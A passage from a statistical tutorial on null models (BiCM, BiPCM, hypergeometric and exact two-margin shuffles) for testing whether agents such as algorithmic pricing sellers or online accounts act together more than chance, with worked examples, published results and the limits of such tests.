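| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 3 |

A and C overlap once in tables 2 and 4 and never in the other three, so their expected overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The hypergeometric model gives 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67. For larger tables, the distribution of the overlap has no known formula and there are too many possible tables to list, so a computer has to draw a large random sample of them.

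The bipartite configuration model, or BiCM, avoids the sampling by keeping both sets of totals only on average. Saracco, Di Clemente and colleagues (2015), in *Randomizing bipartite networks*, introduced it to study which countries export which products. It gives each agent *i* a positive number *x*ᵢ and each occasion *t* a positive number *y*ₜ. The probability that the agent acts on the occasion is

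*p*ᵢₜ = *x*ᵢ*y*ₜ / (1 + *x*ᵢ*y*ₜ).

A computer solves for the *x*'s and *y*'s that make each row's probabilities add up to that agent's activity and each column's add up to that occasion's total. For 50 sellers and 1,000 hours, there are 1,050 equations. Many other sets of probabilities have the same sums. The BiCM uses the set with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to add as few assumptions as possible beyond the totals.

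The BiCM fills each cell independently. Agents *i* and *j* therefore share occasion *t* with probability *p*ᵢₜ*p*ⱼₜ, and their overlap is the number of successes in *N* independent trials with different probabilities. Statisticians call this a Poisson-binomial distribution. Its mean and variance are

mean = Σₜ *p*ᵢₜ*p*ⱼₜ

variance = Σₜ *p*ᵢₜ*p*ⱼₜ(1 − *p*ᵢₜ*p*ⱼₜ).

If all the occasion totals are equal, *p*ᵢₜ is the same for every occasion and the BiCM turns into the BiPCM.

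Neal and colleagues compared nine ways to estimate the probability that each cell contains a 1 under the exact null. The BiCM tied for the most accurate and took about 0.026 seconds for a million cells. In the three-agent example, its probabilities differ from the exact ones by 0.028 on average.

The BiCM's expected overlaps can still be far from the exact values. It gives A probabilities of 0.216, 0.216 and 0.568 for the three occasions, and C probabilities of 0.568, 0.568 and 0.863. Multiplying the two probabilities for each occasion and adding the products gives an expected overlap of about 0.74, nearly twice the exact 0.4. Occasions 1 and 2 each have a total of 1, so under the exact null A and C can never both be there. The BiCM sometimes puts both agents there because it fills the cells independently. The error is much smaller in larger tables with busier occasions, but it doesn't always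 vanish.

### How much the occasion totals matter

A simple formula shows roughly how far off the one-margin models will be. Let *L* be the number of 1s in the table and *k*ₜ the total for occasion *t*. In a sparse table, one with few 1s, the BiCM probability for an agent with activity *d* is close to *dk*ₜ/*L*. The expected overlap of two agents is then

Σₜ (*dk*ₜ/*L*)(*d*′*k*ₜ/*L*) = (*dd*′/*L*²) Σₜ *k*ₜ².

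Let *m* be the mean of the occasion totals and *s*² their variance. Then *L* = *Nm* and Σₜ *k*ₜ² = *N*(*m*² + *s*²). Substituting these gives

expected overlap ≈ (*dd*′/*N*)(1 + ρ), where ρ = *s*²/*m*².

Catalano and Mantegna (2026) derive this approximation in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*. The first factor is the expected overlap in the one-margin models, and keeping the occasion totals raises it by a factor of 1 + ρ. If every occasion has the same total, ρ is zero.

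In the seller example, the expected total is 50 × 0.4 = 20 in a news hour and 50/15, or about 3.33, in any other hour. The mean over all 1,000 hours is 5, and the variance is 0.1 × 15² + 0.9 × 1.67², or about 25. So ρ is 25/25 = 1 and the expected overlap is 10 × (1 + 1) = 20, which means that keeping the occasion totals in the shuffled data removes the false alarm.

The results would differ slightly for an actual table from these sellers, because the hourly totals would scatter around 20 and 3.33 by chance, adding about 4 to the variance. That makes ρ about 1.16 and the BiCM's expected overlap 21.6. The exact null still gives about 20. An occasion with total *k* contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 overlapping pairs regardless of which agents are active, so a shuffle that keeps every total also keeps the average overlap across all pairs.

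The standard deviation is about 3.6 under the exact null and 4.3 under the BiCM. At a 5 per cent threshold, two sellers would need to share about 27 hours to stand out under the exact null or about 30 under the BiCM, compared with 16 under the hypergeometric model.

Germany's noon rule shows how large ρ can get. Suppose every petrol station raises its price at noon on each of 30 days and at no other time. In a table of 720 hours, each station has an activity of 30, so the hypergeometric model gives an expected overlap of 30 × 30/720 = 1.25. The real overlap is 30. Every station acts in one hour out of 24 and none acts in the others, so ρ is 23, and 1.25 × (1 + 23) = 30. A two-margin null also gives an overlap of 30. An hour in which everyone acts adds one to every overlap, in the real table and in every shuffled one, so the analyst can leave it out of the test.

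The approximation fails in dense tables, where *dk*ₜ/*L* can exceed 1 and so is not always a valid probability. This happened in 12 per cent of the cells in Catalano and Mantegna's densest dataset and in none in their sparsest. When it happens often, the analyst should use the BiCM's actual probabilities and treat ρ only as a warning that the occasion totals matter.

### Four models on three real datasets

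Catalano and Mantegna tested the models on real data, using the exact two-margin null as the benchmark. They applied a 5 per cent threshold with the Bonferroni correction and counted the pairs that passed. In the table below, "extra" pairs passed only under the model, and "missed" pairs passed only under the exact null.

| Data | ρ | Exact null | BiCM | BiPCM | Hypergeometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
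| 66 organisms, 4,873 gene families | 0.87 | 882 | 604 (278 missed) | 2,021 (1,139 extra) | 2,067 (1,185 extra) |
| 226 countries, 1,348 products | 0.26 | 672 | 291 (381 missed) | 907 (235 extra) | 1,532 (860 extra) |
| 508 ingredients, 4,454 recipes | 0.02 | 373 | 228 (145 missed) | 236 (137 missed) | 293 (80 missed) |

The hypergeometric model linked 96 per cent of the 2,145 pairs of organisms. The BiCM linked no pairs that failed under the exact null in any of the datasets, but it missed between a third and more than half of those that passed.

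Errors in the predicted mean and variance of the overlap explain most of this. In the genome and trade data, the hypergeometric model and the BiPCM underestimated the mean, so ordinary overlaps looked surprising. The BiCM estimated the mean better but overestimated the variance, so some surprising overlaps looked ordinary. The BiPCM also overestimated the variance, which partly offset its low mean, and it added fewer extra pairs than the hypergeometric model.

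The recipe data behaved differently because the recipes had similar numbers of ingredients. With ρ near zero, ignoring the occasion totals caused little error. All three approximations slightly overestimated the mean, and the hypergeometric model missed the fewest pairs because its variance was closest to the exact variance.

The hypergeometric variance was the closest to the exact null's in all three datasets, which Catalano and Mantegna call surprising and can't fully explain. This isn't always true. In the seller example the BiPCM is closer, with the variance about 13 under the exact null, 10 under the BiPCM and 8 under the hypergeometric model.

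They also tried a hybrid that takes its mean from the BiCM and its variance from the hypergeometric model. It found 761 of the 882 pairs in the genome data and no others, and 651 of the 672 pairs in the trade data plus 100 others. This is promising for tables too large to shuffle many times, but the evidence comes from only three datasets, none of which involves agents acting over time.

In the trade data, ρ is only just above 0.25, yet the BiPCM linked more than three times as many pairs as the BiCM. This also casts doubt on an earlier rule of thumb from Saracco and colleagues, who suggested that the BiPCM is an accurate substitute for the BiCM when the standard deviation of the occasion totals is less than half their mean (ρ below 0.25). For a coordination test, a safer limit would be much closer to zero.

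### Why keeping totals on average costs power

*Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (Cimini, Carra and colleagues, 2021) sorts the four models by whether they keep one margin or both, and whether they keep them exactly or on average. The choice of one margin or both mostly determines the mean of the overlap, and the choice of exact or average mostly determines its spread. If an agent's activity is kept only on average, it varies between random tables and the agent's overlaps rise and fall with it, which widens their distribution.

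The extra width can change whether a pair passes. Neal and colleagues give the example of Milan and Paris, which have 26 firms in common in a table of 196 cities and 100 firms with offices in them. The probability of sharing at least that many is 0.0033 under the exact null and 0.0275 under the BiCM. Their two-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a value below 0.025, so the cities are linked under the exact null but not under the BiCM.

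They also simulated tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, with a tenth of the cells filled. They measured agreement between two models by dividing the number of links that appeared under both by the number that appeared under either. Agreement between the hypergeometric model and the exact null was 0.186 when most occasions had low totals and a few had very high ones, and 0.863 when the totals clustered around a typical value. Logs of software that reacts to occasional news will usually look more like the first case.

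The BiCM scored only about 0.31 in most of the simulations when it used the same threshold as the exact null. With a looser threshold, chosen separately for each kind of table, its average score rose to 0.865. So the BiCM ranks pairs in much the same order as the exact null, but flags fewer of them at the same threshold.

Cimini and colleagues propose adjusting each model's threshold until all four link the same share of pairs, and they find that the resulting networks agree much better. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to map which scientific fields are related. It is a poor test of whether any agents are coordinating, because it links the chosen share of pairs even if none are.

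### Two-margin nulls on social networks

Researchers already use two-margin nulls to look for coordinated accounts. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity of two accounts' hashtags, links and reposts with the similarity expected if the accounts used items at random. Its null approximately keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity.

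Two pairs of accounts in data from a Cuban information operation show why the shuffled data should keep each account's activity. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity score of about 0.74 out of 1. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair had one above 0.9, so its accounts were less alike than most random pairs with the same activity. Under the null, the median score for two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used 10 hashtags to more than 0.9 when each has used 500.

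Across nine datasets, the best method tested ranked an account from an information operation above an ordinary account about 75 per cent of the time. It was nearly perfect for one Venezuelan operation but worse than chance for one Iranian operation, where it ranked the pair correctly only 34 per cent of the time. Unexpected similarity is therefore some evidence of an organised campaign, but ordinary accounts can show more of it than the campaign does.

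*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also uses the BiCM to compare Reddit with Moltbook, a similar site for AI agents. It finds communities that share more users than expected from the communities' sizes and the users' activity. This tests the columns of the table instead of the rows, using the same formulas.

### Tables with more than 0s and 1s

If each cell holds a count, such as the number of price changes an agent made in an hour, the null has to account for both how many times each agent acted and how many cells those actions fall in. Keeping only the first can be misleading. *Beyond node strengths* (Cirulli, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) studies a null for continuous amounts that keeps the sum of each row and column but not the number of empty cells. This null puts a small amount in every cell, so the real amounts, which are concentrated in fewer cells, look surprisingly large.

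Cirulli and colleagues compared this null with two others on 46 real networks. One also kept the total number of filled cells, and the other kept the number of filled cells in each row and column. The first scored best in 32 networks and the second in 14 on a standard measure that weighs fit against complexity, so keeping the sums alone was never the best choice. Murtuza's shuffle of the German wiki had a similar weakness, since it kept the number of edits each agent made but not the number of different pages the agent edited.

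The direction of a price change can matter as well. *Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks* (Gallo, Saracco and Squartini, 2025) extends the two-margin approach to tables with entries of +1, −1 and 0. With +1 for a price increase and −1 for a cut, an analyst could test whether two agents move their prices in the same direction, or in opposite directions, unusually often.

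### Choosing a model

A good first step is to calculate ρ, which takes one line of code. If ρ is close to zero, the hypergeometric model may be enough. Otherwise the analyst should keep both margins, using the exact null if the table is small enough and the BiCM if it isn't. With 1,225 pairs and the Bonferroni correction, a pair needs a p-value below 1 in 24,500, so the exact null requires at least that many shuffles. A sensible compromise is to screen all pairs with the BiCM at a loose threshold, then check the ones that pass against the exact null.

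Software and papers often use other names for these models. Neal and colleagues call the hypergeometric model the "fixed row model", the exact null the "fixed degree sequence model", and the version that keeps both margins on average the "stochastic degree sequence model".

| Model | What it keeps | What it costs | Mean and standard deviation for two of the 50 sellers | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
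| Hypergeometric | Activity, exactly | One formula per pair | 10 and 2.85 | Many false links when occasion totals vary |
| BiPCM | Activity, on average | One formula per pair | 10 and 3.15 | False links when occasion totals vary, though usually fewer |
| BiCM | Activity and occasion totals, on average | One set of equations, then a Poisson-binomial calculation per pair | 21.6 and 4.3 | Misses real links because the spread is too wide; can hide coordination among all the agents |
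| Exact two-margin null | Activity and occasion totals, exactly | Thousands of shuffles or more | 20 and about 3.6 | Can hide coordination among all the agents; gives false links when a shock reaches only some agents, as the other three models do |

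## Drawing the shuffled data and judging the result

The exact two-margin null needs a large random sample of tables with the same row and column totals as the real one. A computer draws them by making many small random changes to the real table that leave every total the same.

### The checkerboard swap

In the example with three agents and three occasions, only five tables have the right totals. This is one of them:

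| Agent | Occasion 1 | Occasion 2 | Occasion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program picks two agents and two occasions at random and checks the four cells where they meet. If the cells form a checkerboard, with 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other, it swaps the 1s and 0s. Otherwise it leaves the table unchanged. For example, agents A and B form a checkerboard on occasions 1 and 3. After the swap, A acts on occasion 3 and B on occasion 1, and every row and column total is unchanged.

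Repeated swaps can reach all five tables, but the program must also visit them equally often, which statisticians call uniform sampling. This requires counting a failed attempt as a step and recording the same table again. There are nine ways to pick two agents and two occasions. Four of them lead to a swap in the table where A and B both act on occasion 3, and three do in each of the other tables. A program that keeps trying until a swap works will therefore be at that one table 25 per cent of the time (4/16) instead of 20 per cent. Because A and B overlap only in that table, the program will overstate their chance of overlapping by a quarter. Programs that sample incorrectly tend to leave out failed attempts, according to Fosdick and colleagues.

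Most attempts fail in many real tables. *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019) reports that only about 3 per cent of the 10,608 possible picks are checkerboards in a well-known table of Darwin's finches. In the table of 50 sellers and 1,000 hours, the figure would be about 1.3 per cent. Picking two 1s at random and exchanging their occasions is more efficient when most cells are empty, and it would work more than 60 per cent of the time in the seller table.

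### The Curveball trade

The Curveball algorithm can make many swaps in one step. *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (Carstens and Kleer, 2017) gives an example with two rows and six columns. If the rows are agents A and B and the columns are hours, A acts in hours 1, 2 and 6, and B acts in hours 1, 4 and 5.

1. Both agents keep hour 1, which they share.
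2. The program puts hours 2, 4, 5 and 6, in which only one of them acted, into a pile.
3. It gives two hours from the pile to A at random and the other two to B.

There are six possible results, including no change. The name comes from baseball cards. *fastball* (Godard and Neal, 2021) compares the trade to two children pooling the cards that only one of them has, shuffling the pile, and each taking back as many as they put in.

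Carstens, Berger and Strona (2018), in *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks*, prove that Curveball samples uniformly and extend it to ordinary networks, directed or undirected. Curveball is also fast. If the busiest of the 50 sellers acts in 120 hours, a formula from Carstens and Kleer implies that Curveball needs at most about 1/34 as many steps as the checkerboard swap before the starting table stops affecting the result, though each step takes longer.

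A trade never changes the overlap between the two agents that make it, because they both keep the hours they share. Their overlap can change only when one of them trades with a third agent, so a two-margin test needs at least three agents. If the table contains just two petrol stations, every shuffled table has the same overlap as the real one and the p-value is always 1, even if the stations share 73 hours.

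Some cells may have to stay at 0, for example if a seller's software is offline at night. Carstens and Kleer handle this by putting an hour in the pile only if both agents could have acted in it. But forbidden cells can make some tables unreachable. Suppose A follows B, B follows C and C follows A. Swaps can't reverse this circle without making an agent follow itself along the way, which is forbidden, so directed networks need an extra move that reverses triangles. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020) adapts Curveball to tables where some cells are more likely than others to contain a 1, but its proof covers only some patterns of forbidden cells.

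### How many steps are enough

No known formula gives the number of steps needed for every table. Neal and colleagues report a rule of thumb of more than four swaps for each 1 in the table, or more than 20,000 swaps for the seller table, which has about 5,000 1s. *Diatom Cooccurrence Shows Less Segregation than Predicted from Niche Modeling*, a study of algae, first tried two swaps for each 1, then used ten because some of the resulting tables were too similar to the ones before. After two swaps for each 1, about 2 per cent of the 1s will not have moved at all. For Curveball, Godard and Neal say five trades per agent are usually enough, which is 250 trades for the sellers.

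Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021), in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences*, studied how many swaps are needed on 509 ordinary networks. The starting network typically stopped mattering after about 20 swaps per link. The program could then continue from the last saved network instead of starting again, and two swaps per link between saved networks were enough for most sparse networks. These figures are only a guide for tables of agents and occasions.

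To check whether the shuffle has run long enough, Dutta and colleagues track how strongly nodes with similar degrees tend to be linked, and test whether that number is still drifting from step to step. They compared four such tests. The best was DFGLS, which economists use to test for drift in time series. The Raftery-Lewis diagnostic stopped the shuffle too early for more than 90 per cent of the networks, which is a more serious error than stopping too late because it produces the wrong null distribution rather than just wasting time.

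To check whether the shuffle has run for enough steps, the analyst can track the overlap of the suspected pair or the sum of the squared overlaps of all pairs. The average overlap across all pairs doesn't work here because no swap can change it. The analyst can also double the number of steps and see whether the results change.

### When the same event can happen twice

A table of 0s and 1s can't show that an account used the same hashtag fifty times. The analyst can instead list every event, with the agent in one column and the item in another, and shuffle one column, as Murtuza did with the names on the wiki edits. This is called label permutation, and one shuffle is enough to randomise the whole list. Suppose account X used #fuel twice and account Y used #fuel once and #news once. After a shuffle, X might have #fuel and #news, and Y might have #fuel twice. Each account still has two events,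 and #fuel still has three uses.

Label permutation is wrong when an agent can act only once per occasion. If an analyst shuffles the sellers' 5,000 price changes this way, nearly 500 will land in an hour that already holds a change by the same seller. If the analyst records each duplicated hour as a single 1, the sellers lose activity. The expected overlap of two sellers then falls from about 20 hours to between 14 and 15, so ordinary pairs start to look suspicious.

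A null model's graph space is the set of networks it can produce, and Fosdick and colleagues show how much the choice of space can matter. In one example, they tested whether barn swallows of similar colour mix more, using encounters among 17 birds that researchers had recorded with proximity tags. The p-value was 0.001 when they reduced repeated encounters to one link and allowed no repeats in the random networks, but 0.852 when they kept the repeats and allowed them in the random networks too. The results differed this much even though only 34 per cent of the pairs that met did so more than once.

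The p-value of 0.001 is for which birds met at all, and the p-value of 0.852 is for how often they met. An analyst studying messages between AI agents also has to choose whether to test which agents exchanged messages or how often they did, and should choose before seeing the p-values.

If links can repeat, the analyst also has to decide how to weight the networks. Four nodes with degrees 2, 2, 1 and 1 can form six different networks, two of which have no self-links or repeats. Equal weighting would produce one of those two in 2 out of 6 draws on average, but stub matching produces one in 8 out of 15 pairings because some networks result from more pairings than others. Fosdick and colleagues argue that a record of phone calls should give each network equal weight, since it makes no sense to connect one person's first call to the other person's second. The same argument applies to messages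 between agents. Their version of the swap gives equal weights by refusing some swaps that involve repeated links.

### Pairs, groups and whole networks

If the question is about two agents, the natural measure to compute in each table is their overlap. For a suspected group, such as the customers of one software vendor, the average overlap within the group is usually more likely to detect coordination. Suppose each of the 45 pairs among ten of the 50 sellers overlaps by 3 hours more than expected. The standard deviation for one pair is about 3.6 hours, so no pair stands out. The standard deviation of the group's average is about 1 hour, so an excess of 3 hours is hard to attribute to chance. The test is valid only if the analyst chose the group before looking at the overlaps.

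To test whether any agents in the market are linked, the analyst needs a single number for the whole table. One option is the sum of the squared overlaps, which rises when some pairs overlap much more than others, but the analyst can't tell from it which pairs are responsible.

### Calculating the p-value

Let *B* be the number of shuffled tables and *b* the number in which the statistic is at least as high as in the real table. The p-value is

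*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*).

Each 1 in the formula stands for the real table, which is one more draw from the same set if the null hypothesis is true. Without the 1s, 999 shuffles with no match would give a p-value of zero, which would mean that chance could never have produced the result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages make this mistake.

With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + *B*), or 0.001 for 999 shuffles. A two-sided test is useful if agents might be avoiding each other or taking turns. The usual method is to calculate a p-value in each direction and double the smaller one, which is why Murtuza's minimum was 2/2,001 rather than 1/2,001.

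Some researchers report a z-score instead, which is the number of standard deviations between the real value and the expected value. Neal and colleagues caution that this assumes a normal distribution. Under the BiCM, two sellers with 41 shared hours have a z-score of 4.5. A normal distribution gives a p-value of about 0.000003 for that score, but the correct p-value is about 0.00003, ten times as large.

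### Testing 1,225 pairs

For the 1,225 pairs of sellers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/1,225, or about 0.00004. These are the approximate BiCM p-values for two sellers with 100 price changes each:

| Shared hours | p-value | Passes at 0.00004? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.0024 | No |
| 40 | 0.00007 | No |
| 41 | 0.00003 | Yes |

Under the exact null, which has a smaller spread, about 36 shared hours would be enough. With the minimum of about 24,500 shuffles, a single match makes a pair fail. A million shuffles would be safer, because a pair at the threshold would have about 41 matches.

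Drawing this many shuffled tables is practical when the tables are of moderate size. Godard and Neal drew 164,710, each covering 102 US senators and 5,086 bills, which was the number they needed for a reliable two-sided test at an uncorrected 5 per cent threshold. This took 27 minutes with Curveball and 11 minutes with fastball, their faster version.

A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those that pass. In the standard version, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below 0.05 × rank/1,225, and passes every pair up to that rank. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no pair passes unless at least 25 do. If software reported those minimum p-values as zero, even a single such pair would pass, under either this correction or Bonferroni.

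The analyst can also record the largest overlap in each shuffled table. A real pair passes the test if its overlap is higher than the largest overlap in at least 95 per cent of the shuffled tables. This corrects for testing all 1,225 pairs at once, and a few thousand shuffles are plenty. If some agents are much busier than others, the analyst should first measure each overlap in standard deviations from its expected value. Otherwise the busiest pairs determine the threshold for all the others.

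### A test on accounts with known labels

Datasets in which the coordinated accounts are already labelled are rare. Silva and colleagues used nine such datasets in their October 2026 study, with about 19 million posts from 152,000 accounts. The platform had attributed about 10,000 of the accounts to information operations. The rest were ordinary accounts that posted on related topics at similar times.

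The similarity score gives more weight to rare items. The null model is label permutation. To save computing time, Silva and colleagues approximated it by drawing random items for accounts at each activity level. They made 100,000 draws for each pair of activity levels, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.00001.

The busier of the two Cuban pairs looked ordinary despite its high score because two busy accounts that pick hashtags at random will both use most of the popular ones many times. Two quiet accounts have far fewer chances to pick the same hashtags.

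Silva and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the p-values into a ranking of accounts. The one that did best on average multiplied each pair's p-values for posts, hashtags and links, then multiplied those products across all of an account's partners. The table shows its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random account from the operation above a random ordinary one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

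| Dataset | Operation accounts tested | Ordinary accounts tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

The average of about 0.75 combines very good results on four operations with poor ones on several others. No variant did well on Iran 6, where the best scored 0.56.

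The products are useful for ranking accounts, but they are not p-values. Three p-values of 0.05 multiply to 0.000125, but if they were independent, chance would produce a product that small about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is 50 times the value of the product. Multiplying across partners also makes an account with many partners look more suspicious, even if each of its p-values is ordinary. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the products are not calibrated, and they did not correct for multiple testing.

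The test was also easier than a real search would be. Only about 10,000 of the 152,000 accounts had enough activity to be included, and about half of those belonged to an operation, compared with 6.5 per cent of the original accounts. If a method flags 75 per cent of operation accounts and 25 per cent of ordinary ones, three-quarters of the accounts it flags in an evenly split sample belong to an operation. That share falls to about 17 per cent when operation accounts make up only 6.5 per cent of the sample.

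Silva and colleagues point out that they estimated each item's popularity from data that include the coordinated accounts. If an operation makes a hashtag popular, sharing that hashtag looks ordinary. This could be a serious problem in the UAE data, where 86 per cent of the tested accounts belonged to the operation, though the method still scored 0.88 there. The method also ignores timing, so two accounts that post the same link a minute apart look no more suspicious than two that post it a year apart. The null model doesn't account for topics or communities either, so some of the similarity it finds may come from shared interests. And because the labels identify the accounts in each operation but not which of them worked together, the study can't show how often the method is right about a pair of accounts.

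## Coordination that the test cannot show

A two-margin test cannot detect a plan that includes every agent in the market, or one that works by keeping agents inactive, because in both cases the coordination shows up in the totals, which the shuffle holds fixed. More shuffles make the test more precise but do not remove this limit.

### Why the average overlap never changes

An occasion on which *k* agents act adds *k*(*k* − 1)/2 to the pairs' overlaps. Adding this up over all occasions gives

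sum of all pairs' overlaps = Σₜ *k*ₜ(*k*ₜ − 1)/2.

The right-hand side contains only the occasion totals, so a two-margin shuffle keeps both the sum and the average.

A table with three agents and four occasions is small enough to check by hand:

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occasion total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and B overlap twice and C overlaps with nobody, so the pairwise overlaps sum to 2. Fifteen tables have these row and column totals. In three of them one pair overlaps twice, and in the other twelve two pairs overlap once each, so the sum is always 2. A and B overlap twice in only one of the fifteen, so the p-value for their overlap is 1/15, or about 0.07.

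Now suppose C acts on occasions 1 and 2, like A and B. The occasion totals become 3, 3, 0 and 0, and only one table fits them, so the p-value for A and B rises to 1 even though the coordination is now complete. If each agent had picked two occasions at random, the probability of all three picking the same two would have been 1 in 36.

The same thing happens gradually in a larger market. Suppose 50 sellers are equally active, and each pair inside a ring shares 10 more hours than any other pair. Under the exact two-margin null, every pair's expected overlap equals the average across all pairs, which rises as the ring grows.

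| Sellers in the ring | Pair inside the ring, compared with the null | Any other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +9.6 hours | −0.4 |
| 25 | +7.6 | −2.4 |
| 40 | +3.6 | −6.4 |
| 49 | +0.4 | −9.6 |
| 50 | 0 | (none) |

With 49 sellers in the ring, the one honest seller has the most unusual record in the market.

The BiCM keeps the totals only on average, which makes coordination slightly harder to detect. On an occasion with total *k*, the agents' probabilities *p*ᵢ add up to *k*, so the expected number of overlapping pairs is (*k*² − Σ*p*ᵢ²)/2, while the real number is (*k*² − *k*)/2. No probability exceeds 1, so Σ*p*ᵢ² is at most *k* and the expected number is at least as large as the real one. The real average overlap can therefore never exceed the BiCM's expectation, however closely the agents work together. This is why the BiCM gave 21.6 shared hours for the 50 unconnected sellers, who actually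 share about 20.

### Two sellers

Two agents form only one pair, so the sum of overlaps across pairs is just their overlap, which a two-margin shuffle cannot change. A two-margin test of the two petrol stations therefore always gives a p-value of 1. In 194 hours, exactly one station raises its price, and the shuffle can only redistribute those hours between the stations, with 97 going to each. The p-value would also be 1 if the stations had shared all 170 of their price-raising hours, or none.

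This matters because experiments on algorithmic pricing usually put two sellers in a market. An experimenter can avoid the problem by pooling markets. Suppose 100 duopolies run separately under the same sequence of cost changes. The experimenter can put all 200 sellers into one table and test whether the 100 pairs of actual rivals overlap more than the 19,800 pairs from different markets. The cost changes reach every market, so the occasion totals account for them.

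With a single duopoly, the analyst can fall back on a null model that preserves one margin, which rules out only chance as an explanation, or can shift one seller's record in time relative to the other's.

### Agreements to act less

Sellers can also collude by leaving their prices alone. Suppose ten sellers each cut prices in 100 of 1,000 hours, then agree to cut in only 10, with each still choosing its hours independently. The agreement removes 900 price cuts, but any two sellers now cut prices in the same hour 0.1 times on average, which is the overlap expected by chance (10 × 10/1,000). A one-margin null doesn't reveal the agreement either, because it also fixes each seller's total at 10 cuts.

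Low activity can also hide other coordination, such as turn-taking. If two sellers made 100 cuts each and never cut in the same hour, a one-margin null would give a p-value of about 0.000015 for zero overlap. If they made only 10 cuts each, zero overlap would happen by chance about 90 per cent of the time.

### The ecologists' dispute

Ecologists argued about this problem for decades, with species in place of agents and islands in place of occasions. *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) traces the debate to 1975, when Jared Diamond described bird species in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that never shared an island. Diamond took these "checkerboard" patterns as a sign of rules about which species can live together. In 1979 Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff compared species tables with random ones that had the same row and column totals. Many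 of the real tables closely resembled the random ones, and Connor and Simberloff concluded that such rules could not be inferred from the patterns.

Critics, including Diamond and Michael Gilpin in 1982, objected that keeping both sets of totals made the test reject the null hypothesis too rarely. If competition has driven a bird species off half its islands, its row total has already halved, and every shuffled table keeps the lower total. Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, called this the Narcissus effect because the null model reflects the competition it is meant to reveal. In a passage quoted by McClain (2007), they add that such tests compare the data with "a particular model of the world", not with randomness itself.

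The defenders' best reply is that letting the row totals vary is worse. Gotelli made random tables using the totals for 17 finch species on 19 Caribbean islands, then tested them with nine null models. A sound test should have rejected about 10 per cent of the tables, 5 per cent in each direction. Averaged over several statistics, the exact two-margin null rejected 6 per cent, as did a null that kept only the row totals. A null that kept the column totals but let the row totals vary rejected 70 per cent. Some species are common and others rare for many reasons, and a test that ignores this will often find competition where there is none. A test that ignored similar differences among sellers would often find coordination where there was none.

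Gotelli also found that ignoring the column totals did little harm. That result should not be applied to pricing logs, where a single piece of news can move the whole market. When the test ignored those totals for the 50 unconnected sellers, it flagged about nine pairs in ten.

To answer the charge of circularity, Gotelli planted a strong checkerboard pattern in a table of 20 species and 20 sites and gradually scrambled it. The two-margin null, with a score that rises when pairs avoid each other, still detected the pattern until about half the cells had been rearranged. This is good evidence that keeping the totals does not erase patterns in who meets whom. It doesn't settle the Narcissus objection, because a shuffle could break up the planted pattern. Gotelli accepts that the totals may "smuggle in" competition and recommends testing them separately.

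Part of the disagreement came from the choice of statistic. Among the birds of Vanuatu, the overlaps vary more in the real table than in any of 1,000 shuffled ones, even though the average overlap has to be the same in every table. But the fixed average makes that result ambiguous. If some pairs avoid each other, other pairs must overlap more than expected, and the spread alone doesn't show which effect caused the other.

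Connor and colleagues (2013) later reanalyzed the island data with a stricter definition, counting a pair of species as a true checkerboard only if their geographical ranges overlapped but they never shared an island. They looked only at species similar enough to compete, and found few, if any, true checkerboards that competition could have produced. The same caution applies to pricing logs, because two sellers whose software runs at different times of day will never coincide, and this is not evidence that they are taking turns.

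The totals therefore belong in the null model, but the analyst also has to examine them directly. The analyst can compare the sellers' activity with their own activity before the suspected agreement, or with that of sellers in similar markets. A fall in activity is weak evidence on its own, since steady costs would also lead to fewer price changes.

### Running both null models

For the occasion totals there is a simple check, the variance ratio, which Gotelli recommends using with a null that keeps only the row totals. For agent *i* with activity *d*ᵢ over *N* occasions, it is

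*V* = variance of the occasion totals / Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ/*N*)(1 − *d*ᵢ/*N*).

*V* is about 1 if the agents act independently, because the variance of their total then equals the sum of their separate variances. A higher value means they bunch together, and a lower value means they spread out. *V* depends only on the row and column totals, so a two-margin shuffle never changes it. It measures the part of the overlap that the two-margin null leaves out. For the two petrol stations, *V* is 1.31, which is 1 plus their correlation. For the 50 sellers, it is about 6.4, all of it due to news.

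The analyst should then test each pair under both nulls and report the results side by side. The table shows how to interpret the results for a pair from the 50 sellers, whose expected overlap is 10 hours under the one-margin null and 20 hours under the exact two-margin null.

| Shared hours | One-margin | Two-margin | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | High | Ordinary | The pair moves with the market. News, a common rule or a market-wide plan could explain it |
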